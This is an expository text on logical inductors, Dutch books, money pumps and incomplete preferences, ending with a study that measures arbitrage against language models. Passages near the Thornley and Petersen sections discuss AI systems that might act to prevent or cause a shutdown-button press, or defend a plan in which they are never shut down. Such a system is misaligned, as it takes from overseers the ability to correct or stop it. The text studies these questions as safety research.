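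A logical inductor must avoid exploitation by infinitely many traders at once, so the algorithm combines them into a pool. Each day it adds one more trader from a list that contains every efficient trader. The pool holds many copies of each trader, with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and the algorithm shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It also multiplies the orders of the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the copies together can lose at most 2 dollars.

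No efficient trader can exploit the prices. If one could, a copy of it with a large enough budget could too. The pool would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 dollars on the other copies, so the pool's gains would also be unlimited. But the algorithm sets prices at which the pool gains less than a dollar in total.

This proof also limits what each trader can win. Suppose the trader that buys a statement and its negation is tenth on the list. It never risks a loss, so all its copies trade in full, and their weights add up to 1/1,024. The pool's gain is at least 2 dollars less than 1/1,024 of the trader's winnings. That gain must be less than 1 dollar, so the trader wins less than 3,072 dollars. After day 10, the algorithm can therefore price the pair at 90 cents fewer than 30,720 times. If the trader is fiftieth on the list, the same calculation gives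 a limit of more than 3 quadrillion dollars.

### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties from the criterion alone, so these properties hold for every logical inductor. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one ticket at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining more than 20 cents each time. The trader can wait for each swing without predicting it. It never owns more than one ticket, so it can never lose much.

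The settled prices are also coherent, because incoherent prices would let a trader repeat one of de Finetti's Dutch books forever. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a ticket every day. If two statements A and B can't both be true, and a ticket on "A or B" settled at 5 cents less than the tickets on A and B together, a trader could buy the first and sell the other two every day.

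A program could get theorems right in the end by pricing everything at zero and changing the price to a dollar when a proof arrives. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 whatever number it receives, although the axioms can't prove this in general. The nth statement says that it does so when given the number n. Each statement is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but that might take billions of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches a dollar, however long the proofs take. If it kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a ticket at that price, wait for the proof, and then buy another the next time the price was that low. The trader would never have more than 90 cents at risk and would gain at least 10 cents per ticket.

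"Logical Induction" compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the others. The inductor's prices also come to reflect logical connections between statements. The prices of "it prints 0 for n", "it prints 1 for n" and "it prints 2 for n" add up to about a dollar by day n, even if nobody can yet tell which one is true.

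When no pattern shows which statements of some kind are true, their prices approach the fraction that are true. Consider statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", for positions so far along that no trader can compute the digit in time. About one in ten should be true. If no efficient method, even one that uses the inductor's prices, can pick out a group of these statements that are true more or less often than that, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price kept falling below 8 cents, a trader could buy at those times, win a dollar on about a tenth of its tickets, and gain at least 2 cents per ticket on average. To limit its risk, the trader would stop buying whenever too many of its tickets were still waiting for a proof. Once somebody computes a particular digit, the price of that statement goes to $0 or $1.

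The digits of pi are fixed, so the 10 percent depends only on what efficient traders can find out about them. If someone found a fast way to predict these digits, the assumption would fail and the prices would have to follow the prediction.

A similar argument shows that the prices are calibrated if the percentage of true statements settles down. If only 70 percent of the statements priced near 80 cents turned out to be true, a trader could sell tickets on them and gain about 10 cents each, so any percentage that settles down must settle near 80. But it may never settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a far-off digit of pi determines whether the statements in a block are all true or all false. Each completed block contains at least 90 percent of the statements so far, so the inductor will look badly calibrated at the end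 of most blocks, even though 50 cents is a sensible price for each new one. The average error will still return close to zero infinitely often, and it stays close to zero on statements where a trader can learn each answer before the next price is due.

### Statements about the prices themselves

A statement can refer to its own price, as in "the price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, the statement is true and the ticket is worth a dollar, but if it is 90 cents, the statement is false and the ticket is worthless. A trader that bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other price would leave the algorithm with no price to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's order to change continuously with the price. The trader must then shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so its order is zero at some price.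 For a sequence of these statements, the prices approach 80 cents so closely that traders can't tell which side of 80 they will fall on.

Logical inductors also satisfy a version of the martingale condition. On day n, the price of the nth statement approximately equals its expected price on a later day, as implied by the inductor's own prices. The price may change as the program has more time to compute, but not in a predictable direction.

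The inductor also mostly defers to its future prices, as Reflection requires. Its price for a statement, conditional on the statement's later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents. Self-referring statements are the exception. Consider the statement that its own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. If the price that day is exactly 50 cents, the statement is false, so the inductor learns to give it a conditional price near zero instead of 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the rule only for conditions that come into force gradually as the later price rises. This exception is more precise than those for forgetting and drugs, because the inductor has a specific reason not to defer to its future price.

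### How long learning takes

None of these results establishes when the prices become good, partly because of how the traders are weighted. Each place further down the list halves a trader's weight, and a trader that recognizes a useful pattern may be very far down.

Part of it is unavoidable, because no logical inductor has a computable schedule for how quickly the prices of theorems approach a dollar. Such a schedule would give, for every statement and every margin of error, a day after which the statement's price must stay within that margin of a dollar if the statement is a theorem. If we could compute it, we could decide whether any given statement has a proof by searching for a proof while checking the price against the schedule. We would eventually either find a proof or see the price break the schedule, since the price of a statement without a proof settles below a dollar. That is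 impossible, because no program can decide which statements of arithmetic have proofs.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To check one list of prices, it has to consider every combination of true and false for the statements in the pool's orders, and 100 unrelated statements have more than 10^30 combinations. It may have to check an enormous number of lists before it finds a good one. It also has no mechanism for choosing which questions to work on, so no one can direct it to a particular one.

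Garrabrant and colleagues offer the logical inductor as a theoretical ideal and suggest that a practical version might cover a limited subject and use very simple traders and approximate prices. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* takes a related approach to language models and includes limited bettors in the training.

### Statements that the axioms can't settle

If a statement can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms, its price still settles, at a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price approached zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on one ticket when it fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar but would own more and more tickets. Since the statement can't be refuted from the axioms, a labelling that makes it true always remains plausible, and under that labelling the trader's wealth has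 no limit.

This trader will never receive a payout, because no proof will ever arrive. It still exploits the inductor under the definition, because it risks only a dollar for an unlimited plausible gain. The criterion is therefore stricter than a ban on Dutch books. It requires the settled prices to meet something like Shimony's standard, in which nothing possible has a price of zero.

Within these limits, the price can depend on how the algorithm weights its traders. For example, one trader might buy tickets on one of these statements whenever they cost less than 90 cents. The algorithm's list of traders may contain repeats, and if this trader fills the first five places, it has 31 times as much money behind it as all the others combined. Each ticket it buys at 90 cents ties up 90 cents of its money and 10 cents of the seller's. The sellers will run out of money first, and no proof will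 ever show that the buyer overpaid, so the price will settle at about 90 cents or higher. With a different trader in those places, the price could settle below 10 cents.

Two inductors with different lists of traders will eventually agree on a far-off digit of pi, but they may disagree forever about a statement that the axioms can't settle, even though nobody can exploit either one. That difference comes entirely from the order in which a programmer listed the traders, although each price could be called the inductor's own opinion, just as a person's starting assumptions are her own.

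The criterion applies to any program that produces prices, even one with no traders inside it, but we can always describe such a program as a market. We pool all the efficient traders, with budgets that shrink fast enough to keep the pool's total possible gain finite. We then add one more trader that takes the opposite side of every order the pool places at the program's prices, so supply equals demand. This trader would eventually go broke if the prices were exploitable, but otherwise it never runs out of money, because it can't lose more than the pool can gain.

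This description depends mainly on the extra trader. If that trader takes the opposite side of the pool's trades at every price, supply always equals demand, and the market doesn't single out the program's prices. If it trades only at the program's prices, it must already have them. So the argument proves that a market could have produced the same prices, but not that anything inside the program resembles a market.

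### Which logic the trades enforce

The prices of a statement and its negation approach a total of 1 because every plausible labelling makes exactly one of them true. An earlier version of the algorithm instead used a trading rule that let anyone with tickets on both S and "not S" exchange the pair for a dollar. Similar rules covered "and" and "or". The designers built ordinary logic into both versions, so the inductor can't be evidence that ordinary logic is the right one.

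Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version of the logical inductor based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. In his version, the prices of S and "not S" don't have to add up to 1 unless we add the assumption that "S or not S" holds.

We can also start with the trades and derive a logic from them. Suppose a market sells goods of any kind, each priced between 0 and 1 dollar. Someone with a ticket that pays if tomorrow has a cloudy morning and rain can't lose by swapping it for a ticket that pays if it rains. Swaps that can never lose therefore behave like logical implication. A dollar behaves like a statement that is certainly true, because no good is ever worth more. Someone who sells a good she doesn't own has to set aside a dollar in case its price rises that far, so her position is worth a dollar minus the price of the good. This behaves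 like "not" and matches the rule for negation in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between true and false.

In such a market, a good and the position that corresponds to its negation can both stay at 50 cents forever, without either one ending up at 0 or 1. A ban on sure profits therefore doesn't determine a logic by itself. Even in the rain example, the bettor could take 20 cents from the agent only because both accepted that exactly one of the two tickets would pay.

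### Bets that nothing can settle

A logical inductor can be almost certain of every case of a general rule without being certain of the rule. It learns to give a price near a dollar to each statement that a particular computation won't find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. But the price of the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent settles below a dollar, because the axioms can't prove that statement if it is true. Coherence allows this gap when there are infinitely many states. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can close the gap and also have prices that become coherent in the limit.

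Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, argue that logical induction tells us nothing about how a statement such as "some number has this property" relates to statements about particular numbers. That is too strong, since the settled price of the first statement can't be lower than the price of any particular case. But it can be higher than all the cases together would justify. They also object that an inductor takes its axioms as given, when a good theory of mathematical belief should explain why we trust some axioms more than others. They would like the explanation to be that those axioms make money on the market.

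Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market starts from bets that events can settle. A ticket on "Bob will die" pays a dollar when he does. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" pays a dollar now, which the holder must return if Bob dies. Neither kind of payout works for a statement such as "some number x is at least as large as every number y". This statement is false, but it looks true if we check only the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens with any other limit, so a ticket valued by checking more and more numbers would be worth a dollar forever. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for complicated enough statements, no computable rule for valuing tickets always approaches the right answer.

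A game replaces the payment rule. The holder of a ticket on "some x" may exchange it for a ticket on any finite set of candidates. The holder of a ticket on "every y" must accept whichever finite set of cases the opponent chooses. In the example, the holder might name all the numbers up to 100. The opponent answers with 101, and simple arithmetic shows that the holder has lost. Someone with a ticket on "every number has a larger one" can always win by waiting for the opponent's numbers and naming a bigger one.

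A price in this market measures whether traders can win the game rather than whether they think the statement is true. A trader who is sure that some number has a certain property, but has no idea which one, wouldn't pay much for the ticket because she couldn't name a winning number. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that traders in their market lack the usual reason to push the price towards their own probability. They connect the price instead to constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires a way to produce an example.

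### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor only sets prices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to agents that make decisions. Choosing is harder in one respect, because an agent that picks one option never finds out what reward the others would have brought, whereas the list of proofs settles every ticket on a theorem, whoever holds it.

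In each of a long series of decisions, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. Efficient programs called hypotheses also output a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and may disregard the hypothesis only if the actual rewards fall short of the promised ones.

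For example, suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between 15 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if some far-off digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 30 cents. When the agent tests this advice, it receives about 10 cents on average, 20 cents less than promised. Another hypothesis recommends the 15 cents and promises 15 cents, which the agent receives. The agent learns to take the 15 cents except in occasional tests, and to value the ticket at about 10 cents.

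Oesterheld and his co-authors build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money and therefore influence. The theory also covers games between several of these agents, but it doesn't predict a single outcome for them, because the agents can settle into many different patterns of play that satisfy the definition.

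## Two traders and two goods: being unexploitable without a utility function

An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a Dutch book, and one with inconsistent preferences can lose money even if it is certain about everything. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. She ends up with an apple again, three pence poorer, and would make the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with less than it began with.

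Decision theorists have proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
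- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

The trader with the carrot breaks transitivity. An example with two people trading food shows that an agent can be unexploitable without having a utility function. People who work on AI safety have often concluded otherwise, because money pumps seem to threaten anyone who breaks a condition such as transitivity.

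### Peppers and mushrooms

The AI researcher Nate Soares gives the example of two traders, Alice and Bob, in a dialogue that condenses two real conversations. The first was a public debate between the researchers John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the second was between Wentworth and Soares the next morning. Wentworth argued that markets are a better model of capable systems than single agents are. Alice's utility is log₁₀(peppers) + log₁₀₀(mushrooms), and Bob's is log₁₀₀(peppers) + log₁₀(mushrooms). A logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10, so doubling her peppers is worth twice as much to Alice as doubling her mushrooms. For Bob it is the other way round. Outsiders can trade with the pair, but only on terms that leave neither of them worse off.

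Once Alice and Bob have made every trade with each other that benefits them both, no outsider can exploit the pair. Suppose an outsider could leave them with fewer peppers and fewer mushrooms in total without making either of them worse off. Then they could have divided that smaller total in the same way themselves and shared what the outsider would have taken, making them both better off. This contradicts the assumption that they had no mutually beneficial trades left.

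Now an outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The pair has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and one of them owns nearly all of both goods, so the decision is up to that person. If it is Alice, losing half her mushrooms hurts her as much as multiplying her peppers by √2 would help. She therefore needs about 12,400 more peppers, and she accepts. If it is Bob, he needs four times as many peppers, or another 90,000, and he refuses. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function of the pair's total peppers and mushrooms can describe what the pair does.

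Knowing the market price isn't enough to tell whether the pair will accept the offer, either. When mushrooms trade at one pepper each, Alice is content to hold 40,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Bob is content to hold 10,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. The pair accepts the offer if Alice is the main owner and refuses it if Bob is. Soares sets the price at 3 peppers, but that price doesn't fit the holdings he gives Alice and Bob. With those holdings, Alice would sell a mushroom for 0.75 peppers and Bob would give 12 for one, so they would still be trading with each other. His conclusion still holds at a price of 1 pepper.

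Soares replies that the pair looks inconsistent only because we add up its goods. It can reasonably treat "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 25,000 peppers" as different outcomes, and then its two answers don't conflict.

### Gains that nobody takes

Wentworth answers that the pair still doesn't behave like one agent, even if we keep track of who owns what. Suppose the pair receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have broken even.

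An agent can therefore be safe from money pumps and still pass up sure gains. Soares and Wentworth agree that safety from pumps isn't enough to imply that an agent has a utility function, and that the missing assumption is that the agent takes sure gains. For example, an agent that won't trade a mushroom for 1 pepper should be willing to trade a pepper for 2 mushrooms, because making both trades would leave it one mushroom better off.

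Soares thinks capable traders would meet this stricter standard. Alice and Bob would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, so that each gained one. They may not need to wait for the second offer. If mushrooms trade at one pepper each, Bob can give Alice a pepper and a half for agreeing to the first offer, and both gain immediately. Soares adds that they could succeed without side payments. If they know they will receive one of two offers with equal probability, either a million dollars for Alice at a cost of 1 dollar to Bob or the reverse, they can agree in advance to accept whichever comes.

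Wentworth points out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't make side deals over the body's energy supply, and that real financial markets are full of people who coordinate badly. Soares accepts this as a description of many existing systems, but not as a forecast for very capable AI. His reply depends on the traders being able to communicate and enforce their agreements. If they can't, a group can pass up gains indefinitely, and no outsider can use that to take what it already has.

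### Preferences with gaps

The pair has incomplete preferences. It prefers one outcome to another only when neither member objects, and it has no preference when they disagree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper also proves that, under suitable assumptions, a family of utility functions can represent an agent with incomplete preferences, much as Alice's and Bob's functions represent the pair.

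An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would take the egg if we added a dollar to it, but someone who can't compare the two may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A gap in the agent's preferences seems to allow a money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. She then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again, which would leave it with the egg but without the dollar.

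But the agent doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has already turned down the egg plus a dollar, so it keeps the album rather than swapping it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

The rule can't force such a choice in longer sequences either, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can see upcoming offers. The agent moves on to a later choice only if something there is no worse than what it gives up. Suppose the rule made it take an option it ranked below a forbidden one. The forbidden option is worse than what it gave up, so by transitivity the option it took is worse too. Everything on offer would then be worse than what it gave up, and the agent wouldn't have moved on.

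In 2023, Thornley used this to argue that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. The best-known theorems about expected utility assume completeness and aren't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics is also about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

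One critic replied that a bettor could swap any two things the agent can't compare, in whichever direction completed a money pump. Another answered that an agent with no preference between the two things has no reason to accept the swaps if it prefers to keep its money. Other critics thought Thornley's objection was only about wording, since everyone knew that the theorems had assumptions. But he is right about the logic, and the theorems depend heavily on the assumption that the agent can compare any two things.

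It also matters in practice, because Thornley wants to use gaps in their preferences to keep AI systems under control. A system with complete preferences will often care whether anyone presses its shutdown button, and may then try to prevent or cause the press. He hopes a system with the right gaps would do neither.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth once wrote that an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom, or the reverse, isn't doing anything wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw that claim and credit Soares with changing Wentworth's mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. From best to worst, John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom.

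Suppose John and David will face one of two situations, with equal probability. In the first, they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, but John would veto the swap. In the second, they have an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni, but David would veto that. Before they know which situation they face, they can sign a contract to give up both vetoes.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
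| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| With the contract | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, which both like less. If the second situation were twice as likely as the first, David could agree to give up his veto with probability one half, and the chance of anchovy would again stay the same. Wentworth and Lorell argue that contracts like this remain worth signing until a single utility function can describe the pair's preferences. They add that a third party could charge a fee for arranging such a contract, and they ask why economists who think no such function describes a market haven't become rich this way.

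Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract. If it can see that mushroom leads to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it can plan to make both swaps and still have no preference between anchovy and the other two. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni without knowing it, so it has no reason to change itself, and somebody else would have to do it.

Filling the gaps in such an agent's preferences doesn't always help, even if the designer plans ahead. Suppose the agent must choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg and a dollar. The other half, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album and a dollar. Whichever good the designer makes the agent choose, half the time it will miss the chance to get that good and a dollar.

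*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns Thornley's idea into a theorem. Petersen's agent compares whole plans. Among the plans it finds acceptable now, it avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when it is unsure what will happen. An agent can therefore take every sure gain it sees and still have no single utility function, contrary to what Soares and Wentworth had agreed.

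A critic objected that the agent only completes its preferences earlier, because it picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had preferred that plan all along. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone the other way. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it may undermine the use Thornley has in mind, because a system that arbitrarily chose a plan in which nobody pressed its shutdown button might then defend that plan.

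Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices over time. If the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about, its choices remain as arbitrary as before. New options can settle some of the arbitrary choices, but never all of them. If the options fall into three groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not between groups, there will always be at least three options among which its choice is arbitrary.

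### "Bayesians are made, not born"

Even if logic doesn't require an agent to maximise expected utility, experience might lead it to do so. Nau and McCardle write that "Bayesians are made, not born". They think people pick up rules for making decisions by imitation and habit, and the rules that work spread through the market. Arbitrageurs take money from people whose rules are inconsistent, so those who survive in the market behave as if they had calculated carefully, even if they never have.

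Wentworth compares coherence theorems to the way traders infer probabilities from option prices. A call option pays the amount by which a share ends up above a stated price. Suppose options at 99, 100 and 101 dollars cost 3.00, 2.40 and 1.85 dollars. If a trader buys one option at 99 and one at 101 and sells two at 100, she pays 5 cents. If the share can only end at a whole number of dollars, she collects 1 dollar if it ends at 100 and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest, the risk-neutral probability that the share ends at 100 is therefore 5 percent. Wentworth thinks we could infer an agent's probabilities and utilities from the trade-offs it accepts in much the same way. He hopes this would explain in what sense a bacterium approximately maximises expected utility and a rock doesn't.

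Option prices are consistent enough for this because anyone who spots a mistake can profit from correcting it, and because the people who set the prices have survived many rounds of competition. To extend the comparison to other agents, we have to assume that:

1. an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation;
2. somebody, or the environment, will actually exploit it;
3. it has no cheaper protection than becoming coherent;
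4. its losses will lead it to change, or lead others to change or replace it;
5. knowing that the result maximises expected utility tells us something about what it will do.

Incomplete preferences are already an exception to the first assumption. Bales adds another, because nobody has constructed a money pump for agents that break continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some outcome, however small. The agent reduces its risk in return, so the loss isn't certain. An AI system that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might behave like this. It wouldn't have to give 100 pounds to every stranger who promised to prevent such suffering, since it could probably find a better use for the money.

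A weaker argument still holds despite these exceptions. Bales notes that theorists can model agents that break continuity, completeness or both, but such models rule out less behaviour. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to predict what a system will do.

### Who would do the exploiting?

Being vulnerable to a money pump does not by itself make an agent lose money. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Bales points out that if an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. The agent can occasionally suffer the same losses by chance, when choices arise in an unlucky order, but those choices aren't selected to target its weak points.

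The logical inductor converges because its designers include every efficient trader in the algorithm, but an agent in the world faces only the traders it happens to meet. On Polymarket, for example, related markets contradicted each other mostly when few people were trading. We should therefore expect consistency where an agent trades often against capable opponents, and much less elsewhere.

Some successful institutions have even kept decision procedures that a clever opponent could exploit. Suppose three company directors have to choose between plans X, Y and Z:

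| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First director | X | Y | Z |
| Second director | Z | X | Y |
| Third director | Y | Z | X |

A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular, like those of the trader with the carrot. Yet many boards in highly competitive industries decide by majority vote. Bales suggests that the risk of exploitation must be small in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. A board could also protect itself by refusing to reopen a decision, so this example doesn't show that boards are vulnerable to repeated losses.

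Coherence also gives no protection against the most common ways of taking advantage of someone. Fraudsters use false information, employers use economic power, armies use force, and good investors know more than their customers. Someone who wants an AI system's money can use these methods instead if its preferences are consistent. Bales concludes that protection against money pumps has some value, but not much.

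### Refusing to trade

The agent may be able to defend itself more easily by trading less. The agent that bought either weather claim at 0.45 and sold either at 0.60 was already safe from Dutch books. If it widened its spread until it bought only at 0 and sold only at 1, it could not lose money to anyone, whatever it believed.

This defence makes the agent miss sure gains. Suppose someone offers it a claim on rain and a claim on no rain for 0.47 each. Each costs more than the agent will pay, so it refuses both, although the pair costs 0.94 and is certain to pay 1. Petersen's agent would avoid this if it knew that both offers were coming, because it would compare the plan of buying both with the plan of buying neither. It could still refuse either claim on its own. Spreads therefore cause agents to miss sure gains mainly when they consider one offer at a time.

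Refusing is harder for the trader with the carrot. She strictly prefers the apple, so when she turns down the last swap to save a penny, she gives up a trade she wants. An agent with a gap in its preferences gives up nothing it wants when it refuses to swap the album for the egg. The threat of exploitation is therefore a much stronger argument against circular preferences than against incomplete ones. A market maker can't refuse trades, but it can quote a spread, so even it doesn't need an exact price for everything.

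Nau and McCardle see reluctance to make small bets as strong evidence that real people's preferences are incomplete. They think a market's prices are usually more exact than any member's, as with Anna's and Ben's overlapping quotes for rain, so competition can make prices nearly exact while the members' preferences remain incomplete.

### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

Katja Grace has asked why an incoherent agent should see losing money for nothing as a problem. The trader paid each penny for a swap that she considered an improvement. She has lost out if she adds up the pennies but done well if she adds up the improvements, and it isn't clear why she should trust the first calculation over the second. Grace still defends the view, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), that coherence arguments push AI systems towards consistently doing whatever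 makes certain outcomes more likely.

Grace sharpens the puzzle with an agent that values an apple at exactly 1 dollar and also at exactly 2 dollars. It will buy an apple for 2 dollars and sell it for 1, or do the reverse, as often as anyone likes. By its own standards, having a dollar more is no better than having a dollar less. If it also values bread in dollars, having more bread is no better than having less. Such an agent may be implicitly indifferent between nearly everything, in which case becoming more coherent is no better for it than becoming less coherent.

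She notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent to everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time. A likely reason is that some of their preferences are firmer than others. Someone who discovers the pump will probably be surer that they want to keep their money than that they prefer carrots to bananas. An agent whose preferences were all equally firm would have no basis for choosing which one to revise.

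Bales describes a case where an agent would have a reason to resist consistency. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove one of these preferences, and it might replace the last with a preference for A over C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original considers a change for the worse. The original would be spending resources to build a successor that acts against the original's wishes.

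None of this protects an incoherent agent from competition. The trader loses her pennies whether or not she regrets it, and if she runs out, someone with more consistent preferences will take her place in the market. Developers can likewise retrain or discard an AI system without its agreement. Grace's puzzle therefore challenges the claim that agents will reform themselves, but not Nau and McCardle's claim that markets will reform them.

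### What pressure would do to advanced AI

Bales considers what this implies for AI systems at least as capable as humans. Developers will work hard to make such systems competent, keep the most capable ones and use AI to improve them further. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should make it less exploitable. But the effort needed to make a system completely unexploitable could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. Exactly maximising expected utility also takes an unmanageable amount of computation when the system distinguishes many possible states of the world.

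Greater intelligence may make consistency harder. Many animals satisfy the conditions for expected utility at least approximately, while humans violate them in various ways, possibly because an agent that notices more differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales treats this as only suggestive.

He concludes that the argument fails as a prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, but that pressure will tend to push such systems towards approximating it, especially in situations they often meet or in which exploitation is a serious risk. The approximation needn't be close. This seems about right, and it fits markets, whose prices are most consistent where trading is heaviest. It also means that a system could be consistent in every situation its developers tested and inconsistent in others.

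Even a close approximation might tell us little, because every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function if we can add any detail we like to the description of outcomes. For example, the trader with the carrot can be described as maximising utility if she values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. She then got what she wanted each time, and nobody exploited her. Soares also adds detail when he defends Alice and Bob by saying that the pair cares who holds the peppers. In their case the detail is plausible, because they plainly do care.

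To make predictions, we therefore need to know something about what the system values. Bales suggests studying how current training methods shape a system's goals, or arguing that capable systems tend to have simple goals. That information must come from outside the theory of exploitation, because a bettor who wants to exploit an agent only needs to know which trades it will accept.

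## Fifteen language models tested for Dutch books

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 language models. They found that a bettor could take money from every model, winning about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent and about 20 cents against the least.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the profit, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the bettor's total stake to 1, counting purchases and sales alike, and use a linear program to find the largest profit she can guarantee, which they call the arbitrage profit. When an agent priced rain and no rain at 0.6 each, the bettor made 20 cents by selling two 1-dollar claims, so the arbitrage profit was 0.10 per dollar staked.

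The arbitrage profit is also the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent ones, meaning those that make the largest gap as small as possible. For example, the coherent prices nearest to 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5, so the profit is 0.1. The proof treats betting as a game.

1. Let p(i) be the stated probability of event i, q(i) its probability under some distribution q, and b(i) the bettor's stake, negative if she sells. Her expected profit under q is b(1)[q(1) − p(1)] + … + b(n)[q(n) − p(n)].
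2. Her guaranteed profit is what she makes in the worst state. This equals her lowest expected profit under any q, because an average can't be lower than its lowest part, and q may put all its weight on the worst state.
3. So she chooses stakes to make the sum large, while an opponent chooses q to make it small. The sum is linear in both choices, and the minimax theorem then guarantees that the result is the same whoever moves first.
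4. If the opponent moves first, she puts her whole stake on the event with the greatest gap between q(i) and p(i), and expects to gain exactly that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the q whose greatest gap is smallest.

The arbitrage profit is zero exactly when some distribution fits all the answers, as de Finetti's theorem requires.

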